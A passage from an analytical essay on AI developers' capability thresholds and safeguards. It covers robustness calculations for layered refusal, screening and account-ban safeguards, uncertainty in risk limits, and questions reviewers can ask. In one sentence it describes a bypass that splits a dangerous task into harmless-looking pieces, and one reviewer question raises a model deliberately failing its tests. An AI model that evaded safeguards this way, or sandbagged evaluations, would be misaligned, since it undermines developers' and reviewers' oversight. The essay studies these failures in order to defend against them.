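Safeguards must also work once they are switched on. Suppose the developer has three: the model's training to refuse, a program that screens requests, and a team that closes suspicious accounts. The developer estimates that each lets through 10 per cent of harmful requests, and requires that no more than 1 per cent get past all three. If the safeguards fail independently, 0.1 per cent get through. The failure rates could all be 115 per cent higher than estimated before the total reached 1 per cent, so the robustness is 1.15.

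But suppose 0.5 per cent of harmful requests use a trick that defeats all three, perhaps by splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces. The total is still only 0.6 per cent. However, if the share of such requests may also exceed its estimate by a fraction h, the robustness falls to 0.43.

The developer has to meet both the timing and the strength requirements, so its overall robustness is the lower of the two values. This reduces policy A's robustness from 1.00 to 0.43 and policy B's from 1.29 to 0.43. Improving the test schedule would not raise the developer's overall robustness until it had dealt with the shared weakness. It could do so by adding a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising a suspicious request, such as offering the dangerous abilities only to customers whose identity it has checked.

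### A limit in the wrong place

The developer chose 8 hours as the limit, but nobody has observed a model cross it and cause harm. AISI says its results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well the same abilities would work against defended systems. Its simulated attacks were on small networks with no active defence, which suggests that the real danger might begin at a longer task length, but it might begin at a shorter one if a criminal with some skill needs the model for only part of an attack.

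A fractional error is no use here, because the nominal error in the limit is zero. The analyst has to supply a width instead. If the true limit may lie h doublings below 8 hours, the robustness becomes

ĥ = (m − a − rt)/(a + rt + 1).

This gives exactly 0.60 for both policies. At that level the limit could be as low as 5.3 hours, with a and r both 60 per cent above their estimates. If the analyst doubles the width, A scores 0.43 and B scores 0.39. As before, she could break the tie by asking how likely growth is to be faster than a doubling in 2.5 months, since an error in the limit also reduces either margin by the same amount.

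Measuring the margin in doublings can also cause trouble. If the limit were 30 minutes, a margin of three doublings would start at just under 4 minutes, in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A limit of 8 hours avoids this, but it is close to the top of the range that existing suites cover. AISI's longest hacking task takes 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take 8 hours or more. METR's January suite has 31 tasks that long, but only 5 have times measured from people, and the rest are estimates. A margin of three doublings would put the trigger at 1 hour, which these suites can measure much better. This is another argument for a large margin.

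Both the score and the limit can be uncertain, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely by the time it reaches the threshold. In August the company didn't believe its models had reached it. METR's plausible range for October was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

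With a range that wide, a company that waits for its best estimate to reach the limit has roughly an even chance of acting late. It could instead act when the upper end of the range reaches the limit, which works much like a safety margin that automatically widens as measurement gets worse. This may matter more in future, since Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

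### What to publish, and what to ask

The developer could publish policy A in a few sentences. It expects serious harm to become likely at a task length of 8 hours, switches on safeguards at 1 hour and tests every four months. The safeguards will be late if the elicitation gap plus four months of growth exceeds three doublings. The developer currently estimates 0.5 doublings for the gap and 1 for the growth. It should also report where each estimate came from, which models and tasks it used, how long the safeguards take to switch on, and how its previous estimates turned out. If its scores depend on how it treats cheating, it should report the scores under each treatment. It can report ĥ too, but only alongside the widths and the failure condition.

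METR published a less formal version of this reasoning in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged the model a low-risk step because the length of tasks it could complete was on trend and OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or access. Readers could therefore see which changes would undermine the conclusion.

Companies may object that such figures would help their competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it allowed METR to publish the growth figure of 1.9 and its confidence interval. A company that can release that figure has little reason to withhold r, and competitors would learn even less from the other three numbers about how it builds its models. OpenAI has gone further and argued that governments should require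 AI companies to track and report signs that AI is accelerating its own development.

A reviewer can learn more from the answers to a few specific questions than from the robustness figure:

- Does the growth estimate include unreleased models, and what would it be if the trend started a year later?
- How much did the score rise when testers used more tokens, different software or different instructions?
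- What is the longest the company has ever taken to get from the start of a test to working safeguards?
- Which versions of the model have staff used since the last test, and did anyone test them?
- If the model were deliberately failing, what evidence apart from the tests would reveal it?
- Has anyone looked for a single method that defeats every safeguard?
- Who chose the limit, on what evidence, and has it moved since the company last came close to it?
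- What will the company do if a model goes from below the trigger to above the limit in a single test?

The last question matters because the policy as described only covers switching on safeguards in time. A company that discovers it is too late needs a different plan, such as withdrawing the model from staff as well as customers, and should write that plan in advance.

Before starting, a reviewer should also settle what she may disclose. At Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence. With that right, a reviewer who can't publish a company's growth rate can still tell readers that her conclusion depends on it.
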